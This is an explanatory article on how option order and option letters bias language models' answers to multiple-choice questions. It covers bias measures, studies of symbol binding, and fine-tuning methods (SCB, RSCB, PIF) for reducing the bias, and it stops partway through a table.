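# Training language models to ignore the order and symbols of multiple-choice options

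## How option order and option symbols sway a model's answer, and how this is measured

A multiple-choice question lists a few possible answers and asks for one of them. Many tests of language models use this format because a program can mark the answers. The best-known, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has about 14,000 four-option questions across 57 subjects. The format is also used when one language model judges the output of others. The judge gets two answers, labelled A and B, and has to pick the better one.

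In both uses, the order of the options and the letters in front of them carry no information about which option is right. But a model's answer often depends on them, so reordering a question's options can change the answer. The letter in front of an option is its option symbol, and the text after the letter is its option content. Selection bias is any dependence of the chosen content on symbols or positions. A model without selection bias has order-invariance, meaning it chooses the same content whatever the order and symbols.

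### From probabilities to a letter

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Evaluators usually need only one step to get a multiple-choice answer. They give the model a prompt containing the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", then count whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D has the highest probability as its choice. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used this method for open models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which did not expose its probabilities, they used the first token it generated.

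Scoring by first-token probabilities compares only the probabilities of the option letters, so the model never has to produce the content of its answer. A letter can have a high probability for reasons unrelated to the option's text. Letting the model write out its answer is probably somewhat safer. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a comparison in which written answers were more robust to reordering than first-token probabilities when the two disagreed.

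Suppose a model is asked which planet is the largest, with the options A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus, D. Saturn, and correctly outputs B. We then reorder the contents to A. Jupiter, B. Mars, C. Saturn, D. Venus. If the model outputs B again, it has switched its answer from Jupiter to Mars, which is selection bias. The cause could be a preference for the letter B or for the second line, and we can't tell which from this test because B is on the second line both times.

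To separate the two, print the letters out of order:

- C. Venus
- A. Saturn
- D. Jupiter
- B. Mars

A model that favours the letter B now outputs B, which is at the bottom of the list. This preference for a particular symbol, wherever it appears, is symbol bias (some papers call it label bias or token bias). A model that favours the second line outputs A. This preference for a place in the list, whatever symbol is there, is position bias. A model that chooses by the options' contents outputs D.

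Zheng and colleagues ran essentially this experiment. They measured bias as the standard deviation of four accuracies, one each for questions whose right answer was A, B, C and D. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points in the normal layout and 5.1 with shuffled letters. It fell to 1.0 when the letters were removed and the model had to write out its chosen option, so the letters accounted for most of the bias in that model. In LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, however, much of the bias remained without letters. In two of the LLaMA-2 models it rose slightly on some tests, which suggests that symbol bias and position bias had been partly cancelling each other. Zheng and colleagues concluded that symbol bias is the more consistent cause and that position bias varies with the model and the task.

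Permanently removing the option letters is a poor fix. For open models, the evaluator then has to compare the probabilities of whole option texts, corrected for length, and this usually lowered accuracy.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) later turned the distinction into two standard tests. One rotates the letters while each option's content stays on its line, and the other moves the lines while each option's content keeps its letter. Most other studies reorder the contents under fixed letters A to D, so they measure the sum of both biases.

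### Fine-tuning in brief

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on examples that pair an input with the desired output, here a question with its right answer. The training adjusts the model's weights so as to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the desired tokens a low probability. For a question $x$ and a target answer $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ it is

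$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the target is only the letter of the right option, the loss is the negative logarithm of that letter's probability. Many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) because adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. These adapters have only a small fraction as many parameters as the model.

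The bias can remain even after a model is fine-tuned on thousands of correct answers. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, when they used LoRA to fine-tune the open LLaMA2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on MMLU. Their figures make a good worked example for the main measures.

### Moving the right answer

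The answer-moving test, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, reruns a whole benchmark with every correct answer behind the letter A, then again with every correct answer behind B, and so on. A model that goes by content gets the same score each time. Xue and colleagues condensed the outcome into one number, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$, the mean absolute change in accuracy:

$$\mu_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\text{Acc}_i - \text{Acc}_0\right|$$

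Here $K$ is the number of options, $\text{Acc}_0$ is the accuracy on the ordinary test, and $\text{Acc}_i$ is the accuracy when every correct answer is at symbol $i$. A lower score is better.

The fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B scored 54.6% on the ordinary test. It scored 65.7% when every right answer was at A (+11.1 points), 45.6% at B (−9.0), 58.4% at C (+3.8) and 47.8% at D (−6.8). The mean absolute change, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$, is 7.7 points. The signed changes average only about −0.2, so an ordinary score, with right answers spread over all four letters, does not reveal the bias. LLaMA2-13B, fine-tuned on the same questions, had a $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ of 3.8. It lost 4.4 points at A and gained 5.4 at B, the reverse of the smaller model's pattern, so evidently neither the model family nor the training set fixes the direction of the bias.

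### Agreement across orders

The answer-moving test compares averages over a benchmark. A second group of measures follows single questions through their different orders. Four options can stand in 4! = 24 orders. Let $n_k(q)$ be the number of orders in which the model picks content $k$ of question $q$. Plurality agreement, or PPA, is the share of orders that go to the most frequent content, averaged over all questions in the test set $D$:

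$$\text{PPA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\frac{\max_k n_k(q)}{K!}$$

Xue and colleagues give an example in which the model sees a question's four options in all 24 orders and picks the four contents 8, 11, 5 and 0 times. The question's PPA, the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer, is 11/24, or 0.458. This is a poor value, since the lowest possible PPA with four options is 6/24, or 0.25. The fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B had an average PPA of 78.9% on MMLU, or about 19 of 24 orders.

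The example also shows that PPA doesn't measure whether the content a model picks most often is correct. The question describes a driver who brakes hard to miss a ball and a parent who teaches the children the xylophone, and asks which of the two did something clearly wrong. The sensible answer is neither, which is the only content the model never picked.

Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore report two figures side by side, and define them differently for two options and for four. For a pair of options, consistency is the share of pairs in which the model makes the same choice in both orders, and consistent accuracy is the share in which it is right in both. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the contents chosen in the two orders, $c$ for the correct one, and $N$ pairs:

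$$\text{Con} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}[z_1 = z_2], \qquad \text{CA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}[z_1 = z_2 = c]$$

For four options, consistency is the same thing as PPA, and consistent accuracy is the share of questions whose most frequent choice is correct:

$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k n_k(q) = c\big]$$

The four-option version is much more lenient, because a question can count as correct even if the model got it wrong in most orders. Consistent accuracy can even be higher than plain accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without debiasing has a consistent accuracy of 78.9% and a plain accuracy of 73.0%.

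With two options, a model that changes its choice when the order is swapped is right in one order and wrong in the other. Its accuracy therefore equals its consistent accuracy plus half the share of inconsistent pairs. On MT-Bench, where the model judges pairs of chatbot answers, the same Llama model had an accuracy of 59.6%, but its consistency was only 25.2% and its consistent accuracy 22.2%. The remaining 37.4 points of accuracy came from pairs on which it was right in only one order. Random guessing would give 50% consistency and 25% consistent accuracy, and only a strong bias towards one letter or position could make the model so much less consistent than that.

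### Two toy models

Two imaginary models bring out what each measure can miss. Suppose a four-option test with right answers spread evenly over the letters.

The first model always outputs A, and its ordinary accuracy is 25%. Moving all the correct answers to A raises its accuracy to 100%, a change of 75 points. Moving them to B, C or D lowers it to 0%, a change of 25 points each time. So $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ is (75 + 25 + 25 + 25)/4 = 37.5. Each option's content appears at A in exactly six of the 24 orders, so the model's PPA is 25%, the lowest possible value.

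The second model picks a letter at random each time. It scores about 25% wherever the right answers are placed, so its $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ is close to zero. Its PPA is a little over a third, because in 24 random draws it will usually pick one option's content somewhat more often than the others.

| Model | Accuracy | $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs A | 25% | 37.5 | 25% |
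| Picks at random | about 25% | near 0 | a little over 33% |
| Always picks the right content | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The random model scores as well as a perfect one on $\mu_{\text{bias}}$. PPA distinguishes these two, but it barely distinguishes a purely random model from a purely biased one. Even a perfect score on both measures would not guarantee good answers, since a model that always picked the longest option would also get one.

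Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, put this on an exact footing. They ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every content visits every letter once. A question on which the model sticks to one content then adds one answer to each letter, and cannot make the overall distribution uneven. Only questions with changing answers can. If $f$ is each letter's share of all answers, $g$ its share among the questions whose answer changes, and FL (the flip rate) the proportion of such questions, then

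$$f = (1-\text{FL})\cdot\frac{1}{K} + \text{FL}\cdot g, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{std}(f) = \text{FL}\cdot\text{std}(g).$$

The usual bias score, which measures how unevenly a model uses the letters, is the product of the flip rate, or how often the model's answers change, and how unevenly its letter choices are spread on the questions where they do. A model that always picks A has a flip rate of 100% and the greatest possible unevenness. A model that picks at random flips on 63 of every 64 questions, with almost no unevenness. Accuracy in the answer-moving test splits in a similar way, with the flip rate as one factor.

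In 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had nearly equal probabilities. The lopsidedness followed the model's general preference for certain letters. Part of the link between flip rate and accuracy is arithmetic. Every flipping question yields at least one wrong answer among its $K$ rotations, so a model with 95% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 20% of them. Ok and colleagues also found the link where this ceiling did not limit the flip rate. Still, a strong model has little room to show bias on an easy test, so a new model may seem free of bias only because the test is easy. *Bits or permutations?* describes a July 2026 study that ran every answer order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where base accuracy was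 between about 60% and 95%.

### How large the bias is

The first measurements, by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 percentage points between the best and worst orderings for GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT. These gaps are extremes because they used the right answer to find the order that helped or hurt most on each question. An ordinary reshuffle of a test has a far smaller effect. They suspected that order affects the answer when a model is uncertain between two or three options, and the later finding on flipped answers and near-equal probabilities supports this.

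Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported results of the gentler answer-moving test for six models. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the original order, 68.2% with all right answers moved to A, and 41.2% with all moved to D, giving a $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ of about 7.8. In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original and a shuffled order. Scores fell by between 6% (Llama-3-70B-Instruct) and 27% (Falcon-40B-Instruct) of their original value. Scores can't rise under this rule, so only the size of the drop is informative, and lucky guesses account for some of it.

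Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest source on recent models, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They ran the answer-moving test on MMLU with eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They measured the gap between the best and worst of the four runs, which is larger than $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ on the same data; for the fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B above, it would be 20.1 points. They used four kinds of prompt, which either asked for a direct answer or invited the model to reason step by step first, each with or without five solved examples ("five-shot"). All eight models ran with their built-in thinking modes off.

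| Gap in points | Direct | Direct, five-shot | Step by step | Step by step, five-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

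Li and colleagues conclude from these results that larger models have much less bias. The table supports this from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but hardly at all beyond 8 billion. When asked for a direct answer, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model has nearly twice the gap of the 8-billion one, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2.

Adding solved examples left the gap about the same or slightly smaller for most models, but widened it to 56.9 points for the smallest model and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Li and colleagues suspect that some letters appear more often than others among the examples' correct answers. Zheng and colleagues (2023) had seen something similar in LLaMA-30B, which avoided C without examples and leaned towards it with them.

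Step-by-step reasoning does much better, narrowing the gap in six of the eight models. Without solved examples, no gap exceeded 5.1 points. In 2023, by contrast, the same kind of prompt reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy spread on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5 and did not reduce it on ARC-Challenge. A plausible reason is that newer models work out the content of the answer first and then find its letter, though neither study tests that. Li and colleagues also call models with an extended thinking mode nearly immune, but their evidence comes only from DeepSeek models, one of which was almost even across the letters before thinking was switched on.

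The good English results do not hold in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese, 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic and 27.5 for Qwen3-30B in Japanese. Only DeepSeek-V4 stayed below 4 points in all five languages. The non-English tests used 25 questions per subject, so a difference of a point or two could be noise, but gaps of more than 20 points are too large to be noise.

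### Correcting the bias with and without training

One can intervene on a model's outputs, on its internal components, or on its weights through further training.

The most direct way to correct a model's outputs is to ask each question in several orders and average the probabilities that each option's content receives. With $n$ options, this takes $n$ runs per question if each content appears once under each letter, and $n!$ runs if every order is used. PriDe (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) needs less computation. It rotates the contents on a small sample of questions, uses the averaged log-probabilities to estimate how much the model favours each letter, and divides that preference out of the model's probabilities on all other questions. For models that judge pairs of answers, *CalibraEval* (2024) learns, without labelled data, a correction that keeps the verdict the same when the two answers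 swap places.

Other methods modify the network's internals. *UniBias* (2024) finds and masks attention heads and feed-forward vectors that push the model towards particular answers regardless of content. *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options* (Choi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bias Node Pruning, which deletes parameters that contribute to the bias.

None of these methods needs training, so training is worthwhile only if it fixes what they leave unsolved or avoids the extra computation they need. Ok and colleagues measured how much bias remains after the output methods are applied. On questions with at least three options, accuracy differed by an average of 16.7 points between the best and worst letter for the right answer. PriDe cut this gap to 9.6 points but did not change the flip rate. It applies the same correction in every order and does not link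 the answers across orders, so the answers still change but are spread more evenly over the letters. Combining each order with its reverse cut the gap to 8.2 points and removed about a third of the flips. But accuracy rose by only 2.8 points, while the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. This method also requires a second run for every question whenever the model is used.

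Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of method. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge on MT-Bench, CalibraEval raised consistency from 25.2% to 42.1%, PriDe to 46.2% and UniBias to 59.4%. All the trained versions were above 80%. Masking components also sometimes reduced accuracy. On RewardBench, another test for judges, UniBias lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 79.3% to 66.6%. The team has its own training method to promote, so its settings for the rival methods deserve some suspicion. The advantage of training also shrinks as models grow. Qwen3-32B started at 83.4% consistency on MT-Bench, PriDe raised it to 86.1%, and the trained versions reached between 86.5% and 91.6%.

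Training, then, is most useful for a small or medium-sized model that has to answer many questions quickly, where several runs per question or a long chain of reasoning would take too much time or compute. The trained model answers once, whatever the order of the options, and its answer needs no correction. The content of the training matters a great deal, however, since the LLaMA2-7B with a $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ of 7.7 had already been through supervised fine-tuning on right answers. Xue and colleagues attribute the bias to weak symbol binding, meaning that the model is poor at tying each symbol to the content it labels in a given question. Their remedy, Point-wise Intelligent Feedback (PIF), adds deliberately wrong answers to the training.

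## Symbol binding as an explanation of the bias

Symbol binding is an older idea than the work on fine-tuning. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) introduced it in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* while comparing two ways of putting a multiple-choice question to a model. Most evaluators at the time used cloze prompting, in which the evaluator gives the model only the question, computes how probable each option's text is as a continuation, and counts the most probable text as the model's choice. This takes at least one run per option, and a right answer can lose simply because its wording is unusual. Robinson and colleagues argued for the now familiar lettered format, which takes only one run.

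The lettered format fails if the model can't connect each letter to its option. GPT-3 chose A for a list that began with pizza, and chose A again when the list was reversed and began with French beans. Robinson and colleagues called this ability multiple choice symbol binding, and devised PPA to compare models on it. On 100 science questions from the OpenBookQA test, OpenAI's Codex and its largest InstructGPT model had a high PPA. GPT-3's was about half as high, and the much smaller GPT-2's was close to the 25% minimum. Codex and InstructGPT both started from GPT-3's weights, so further training must have made the difference. That training also changed which format worked better. GPT-3 scored 57.4% on OpenBookQA with the best form of cloze prompting and 41.4% with letters, while Codex scored 65.6% with cloze prompting and 83.0% with letters.

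Robinson and colleagues defined a model as having the symbol binding ability if its answers are order-invariant. This definition caused no problem when they only wanted to rank models, but under it, explaining a model's sensitivity to order by poor binding is circular.

### The argument and its test

Xue and colleagues make binding do that work. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model can get a question wrong because it does not know the right content, or because it knows the content but outputs a symbol it favours.
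2. A model that outputs a favoured symbol in place of the right one has a weak tie between symbols and contents, so better binding should mean less selection bias.
3. PPA measures binding.

If all three hold, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ should fall whenever PPA rises. To test this, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two versions each of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. The training target was either the letter of the right answer alone or the letter followed by the option's content, which they hoped would strengthen the link between letter and content. At test time both versions output only a letter. They were tested on MMLU, its four subject groups, and CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. The table gives the change, in points, from adding the contents to the training target.

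| Test questions | 7B, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ | 7B, PPA | 13B, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ | 13B, PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | −2.6 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −2.1 |
| Social science | −2.3 | +1.2 | +3.4 | −1.0 |
| Humanities | −2.1 | +2.4 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Other subjects | −4.9 | +1.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| All of MMLU | −3.0 | +1.6 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

The two changes have opposite signs in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the exception, the larger model on "other subjects", both measures fell slightly, and Xue and colleagues suggest treating its PPA as unchanged. But if a change of 0.3 points counts as no change, three of the other 11 comparisons no longer show opposite changes, because their PPA moved by 0.3 points or less.

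The comparisons also overlap, because the MMLU row pools the four rows above it and all five come from the same fine-tuned models. The twelve results therefore come from four pairs of models, with each of two model sizes trained once on MMLU and once on CommonsenseQA. The signs are opposite in all four pairs, which would happen one time in sixteen if each sign were equally likely to be positive or negative.

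The experiment also did not reliably improve binding. On MMLU, adding the contents raised the smaller model's PPA but lowered the larger one's. The table therefore shows that the two measures tend to move in opposite directions, but not that improving binding reduces bias.

### Why the correlation is partly built in

PPA and $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ both measure how stable a model's answers are when the options move. At a PPA of 100%, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ must be zero. Below 100%, it follows from the decomposition by Ok and colleagues that if the unevenness of the letter choices stays the same, fewer flips necessarily mean less bias, whatever caused the flips.

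The two measures can still diverge, because PPA is barely affected by how unevenly the model uses the letters. On MMLU, adding the contents raised LLaMA2-7B's PPA from 78.9% to 80.5%. The share of orders in which the model departed from its favourite content thus fell from 21.1% to 19.5%, or by about a thirteenth. If the unevenness had stayed constant, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ should have fallen from 7.7 to roughly 7.1, but it fell to 4.7. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from more even use of the letters, and the answer-moving test supports this. With contents added, the model's gain of 11.1 points at A became a loss of 4.9, and it gained at C and D instead. Its preference among the letters was also weaker, while its answers were only slightly more stable.

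Another variant, which gives the letter extra weight in the loss, is a counterexample. Compared with the version trained on letters and contents, it lowered the 7B model's $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ on MMLU from 4.7 to 3.0, but also lowered its PPA from 80.5% to 79.8%.

Xue and colleagues also offer a proof that the two measures are inversely related. It starts from a single question. Let $a_0$ be 1 if the model is right in the original order and 0 if it is wrong, let $a_i$ be the same for the order with the right content at symbol $i$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the average of the $K$ values $a_i$. The question's own bias is then

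$$v_{\text{bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|a_i - a_0| = \begin{cases} \bar{a} & \text{if } a_0 = 0 \\ 1-\bar{a} & \text{if } a_0 = 1 \end{cases}$$

Next, the proof lets the $K$ orders of the answer-moving test stand in for all $K!$ orders, and sets the question's PPA to

$$v_{\text{ppa}} = \begin{cases} 1-\bar{a} & \text{if } a_0 = 0 \\ \bar{a} & \text{if } a_0 = 1 \end{cases}$$

It follows that $v_{\text{bias}} = 1 - v_{\text{ppa}}$.

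The expression for PPA assumes that, with four options, four orders can represent all 24 possible orders. It also assumes that the model's choice in the original order matches its most frequent choice. Xue and colleagues concede that this happens only with probability $v_{\text{ppa}}$, but add that fine-tuned models usually have a high PPA. Finally, it assumes that whenever the most frequent choice is wrong, all the wrong choices fall on the same content. Suppose a model always outputs A and the four orders are rotations of the list. The model picks four different contents, so its PPA is 25%. But it is wrong in three of the four orders, so for a question it missed in the original order, the formula gives 75%.

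The step from a single question to the whole benchmark is a more serious gap in the proof. $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ averages accuracy over all questions before taking absolute values, so gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The proof takes absolute values for each question separately, which prevents this cancellation. A model that always outputs A and one that picks letters at random both have an average $v_{\text{bias}}$ of 37.5 points, but $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ is 37.5 for the first and about zero for the second. The proof therefore concerns instability in general, not the preference for particular letters that $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ was meant to detect. If the proof did succeed, it would weaken the hypothesis more than support it, because a correlation that follows from the definitions is not evidence about causes.

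### Binding as a skill of its own

Testing the hypothesis properly requires a measure of binding that doesn't rely on reordering hard questions. One way to do this is to use trivial questions. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) built a test from items such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model they tried could produce "yellow" without the list, so the only thing left to get wrong was the letter. They put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, so a model that always gave the same letter would score 25%.

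OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, acquired this skill quite suddenly. Between 80,000 and 100,000 steps of its original training, its score on the colour test rose from near chance to near 100%, while it still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025) found in *Fine-Tune on the Format First* that a smaller model, OLMo-1B, still scored only 31.0% on the four-colour test at the end of its training when it had to give a letter. When they compared the probabilities of the colour words instead, it scored 97.0%. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the two figures were 24.6% and 58.6%. The comparison slightly favours word scoring, because that method shows the model no list of options and the colour question already contains the right answer. Still, the model clearly had information that it could not express as a letter.

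Bunn and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 32,000 lettered questions, half from SciQ and half from SWAG, a test of everyday situations. Its score on the four-colour test rose to 100%, though it scored only 85% with ten colours. On ARC-Easy, which was not in the training data, its score rose from 24.7% to 57.9%, compared with the 46.1% it had reached by word-scoring. Training on SWAG questions alone helped much less, as the model then scored 81.2% on SWAG's own test but 67.0% on the four colours. Evidently a model can learn to answer one kind of lettered question well without becoming reliable at binding in general, which fits what Xue and colleagues suspect of their fine-tuned LLaMA2 models. Bunn and colleagues expected the training to reduce letter preferences too, but they measured only accuracy.

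Binding also happens at a particular place in the network. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a vector, the hidden state, to the next. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran OLMo 7B Instruct on the same question twice, with the right answer at a different letter each time. They then copied the hidden state at the last word of the prompt from one run into the other, one layer at a time. Copying layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the output to the other run's letter, while copying an earlier layer usually was not. A single attention head, a component that fetches information from earlier in the text, accounted for the effect at that layer. Later layers mostly raised the chosen letter's score. The same layer mattered for questions about colours and for HellaSwag, a much harder sentence-completion test, so the model seems to use the same mechanism for easy and hard questions.

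Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked further back in the prompt. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. At the line break after the last option, the probes could identify which line held the winning content. With the letters shuffled, the probes could still identify the winning line there, but they could identify its letter only just before the answer. When the researchers edited these signals, only the late one had much effect on the output. This suggests that the models first choose an option's content and later look up its symbol, leaving a point at which a favoured letter could interfere, though Wong and colleagues did not test whether it does.

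The best direct evidence that a model can hold the right pairing and still output the wrong token comes from *Legible Failures* (2026), which tested 16 public models on recalling pairings given in the prompt. When a model failed, a linear probe could, on average, still recover the correct pairing from the hidden state. Steering the hidden state towards the probe's reading could also correct errors. These results make the first premise of Xue and colleagues considerably more believable, although the tests did not use multiple-choice questions.

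It doesn't show that such failures cause most of the bias. Many of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested were perfect or nearly perfect on the colour task but did far worse on MMLU, which suggests that most errors come from hard questions rather than poor binding. They also found that the scores of the competing letters were closer on harder benchmarks, even when the model was right. A slight preference for one letter could then change the answer even when binding works, which would explain why flips are concentrated on questions with two nearly equal options. Wiegreffe and colleagues also list letter preference as one reason why binding fails, which reverses the causation that Xue and colleagues propose.

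### The training data as a rival cause

Xue and colleagues also offer a rival explanation. In their abstract they say the bias is "primarily due to" inadequate symbol binding, but in their discussion they conclude that it "primarily stems from the training data". Their first piece of evidence is that bias is lower when the right answers are spread more evenly over the letters. In the MMLU training set the shares are 22.2% A, 25.8% B, 26.9% C and 25.1% D, while in CommonsenseQA each of the five letters has between 19.4% and 20.4%. With letters as the training target, $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ was 1.3 on CommonsenseQA against 7.7 on MMLU for the 7B model, and 2.8 against 3.8 for the 13B model. Their second is that training on randomly reordered questions reduced the bias considerably. Reordering evens out the letters, but it could just as well improve symbol binding, so this result is consistent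 with both explanations.

The comparison between the datasets is weak too, because they differ in difficulty as well as balance. The 7B model scored 79.8% on CommonsenseQA and 54.6% on MMLU, and an easier test leaves less room for flips. Difficulty may matter more than the balance of answer letters in the training data. Within MMLU, the 13B model had a $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ of 6.2 on STEM questions, where its accuracy was 46.9%, and 1.9 on social science, where it was 68.1%. The training data was the same for both figures, and 1.9 is lower than the $\mu_{\text{bias}}$ of the same base model after training on the balanced CommonsenseQA.

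The direction of the bias also doesn't match the letter frequencies of the training answers. A model that had learned those frequencies would avoid A and favour C, but LLaMA2-7B favoured A, the rarest answer, far more than any other letter. LLaMA2-13B, trained on the same questions, lost accuracy at A, as expected, but it also lost some at C, the most frequent answer. Adding contents to the training target reversed the 7B model's preference for A without changing the letter frequencies.

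Some of the preference exists before fine-tuning. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that Llama 2 leaned towards C and Llama 3 towards D on questions from the American bar exam, and that both preferences shrank as the number of training examples grew. It interprets this as the models learning the task rather than copying the distribution of right answers. It measures how often a model selects each letter too much or too little, and Zheng and colleagues had avoided such counts because an uneven spread of right answers distorts them. But if a letter preference exists before fine-tuning and more examples weaken it, uneven training answers can be at most part of the cause.

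## Point-wise feedback on constructed negative instances

If weak symbol binding causes even part of selection bias, training a model to connect letters with contents should reduce that bias. Xue and colleagues arrived at PIF through three simpler training methods, each adding one component to the previous one. The planet question from earlier illustrates all of them. Its options are A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus and D. Saturn, and the right answer is B.

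### From the letter to the letter with its content

The simplest method trains the model to output only "B", so the loss is $-\log p_s$, where $p_s$ is the probability of the right letter. The loss is 0.69 when the model gives B a probability of 50%, and 0.11 at 90%. Because the loss depends only on this probability, the model can lower it either by working out that Jupiter is the largest planet and finding its letter, or by raising the probability of B for some other reason.

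Symbol-Content Binding (SCB) is their name for the version with contents in the training target, here "B: Jupiter". The loss is now an average over all $n$ tokens of the target, the letter first and then the content:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SCB}} = -\frac{1}{n}\left[\log p_s + \sum_{t=2}^{n}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

As before, $x$ is the question, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the target's tokens before token $t$.

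Writing out the content after the letter is less useful than it sounds, because when the model predicts "Jupiter", the letter B is already in its input and it can copy whatever text follows B in the prompt. This teaches the model to go from letter to content. Answering with a letter needs the opposite direction, since Wong and colleagues found signs that models first select a content and then look up its symbol. SCB also gives the letter less weight. In an eight-token target, the letter is only an eighth of the average, although it is the only token the model outputs at test time. Either problem could explain why SCB did not reliably reduce the bias. Xue and colleagues did not test the first, but their next method addresses the second.

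### More weight on the letter

Reweighting Symbol-Content Binding (RSCB) keeps the SCB loss and adds a second term for the letter:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RSCB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SCB}} + \beta\,(1-p_s)^{\alpha}\,(-\log p_s)$$

The last factor is the same loss on the letter as before, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The middle factor shrinks the extra term when the model is already confident in the right letter. Xue and colleagues took it from focal loss, a technique from object detection that stops easy examples from dominating training. They reasoned that the model already attends enough to the letter on easy questions, so only hard questions need the extra weight. They set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

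For an eight-token target, the letter's weight then works out as follows:

| Probability of the right letter | Weight from SCB | Weight added by RSCB | Loss added by RSCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.081 | 0.187 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| 90% | 0.125 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The added weight is at most 0.1, which matters much more for long targets than for short ones. If a target has 30 tokens, the letter's weight can rise to four times its SCB value. In a short target like "B: Jupiter", if we count the letter and the planet as one token each and ignore the colon, the letter's weight rises from 0.5 to at most 0.6.

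### Twelve wrong answers from one question

The first three methods train only on right answers, as is normal for supervised fine-tuning. Shadi Hamdan and Deniz Yuret note, in a paper whose abstract appears in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *LLMs learn more when given incorrect answers to MC questions* (2025), that training usually includes wrong or rejected answers only in a later phase, when models learn from human feedback. People then typically compare several of a model's outputs and mark the best one, which is slow and expensive.

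Multiple-choice questions don't need human judges, because the answer key already identifies the right option. A short program can therefore generate as many wrong answers as needed. PIF's program puts any of the question's letters in front of the content of any wrong option. Each resulting string is a negative instance, which the model should not produce. Xue and colleagues call the feedback "intelligent" because it needs no human annotation. The name overstates the method a little, since the program doesn't take into account what the model itself would have answered.

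With four contents and four letters there are 16 possible strings. One is the right answer, 12 are negative instances, and PIF never builds the other three:

| Content | With A | With B | With C | With D |
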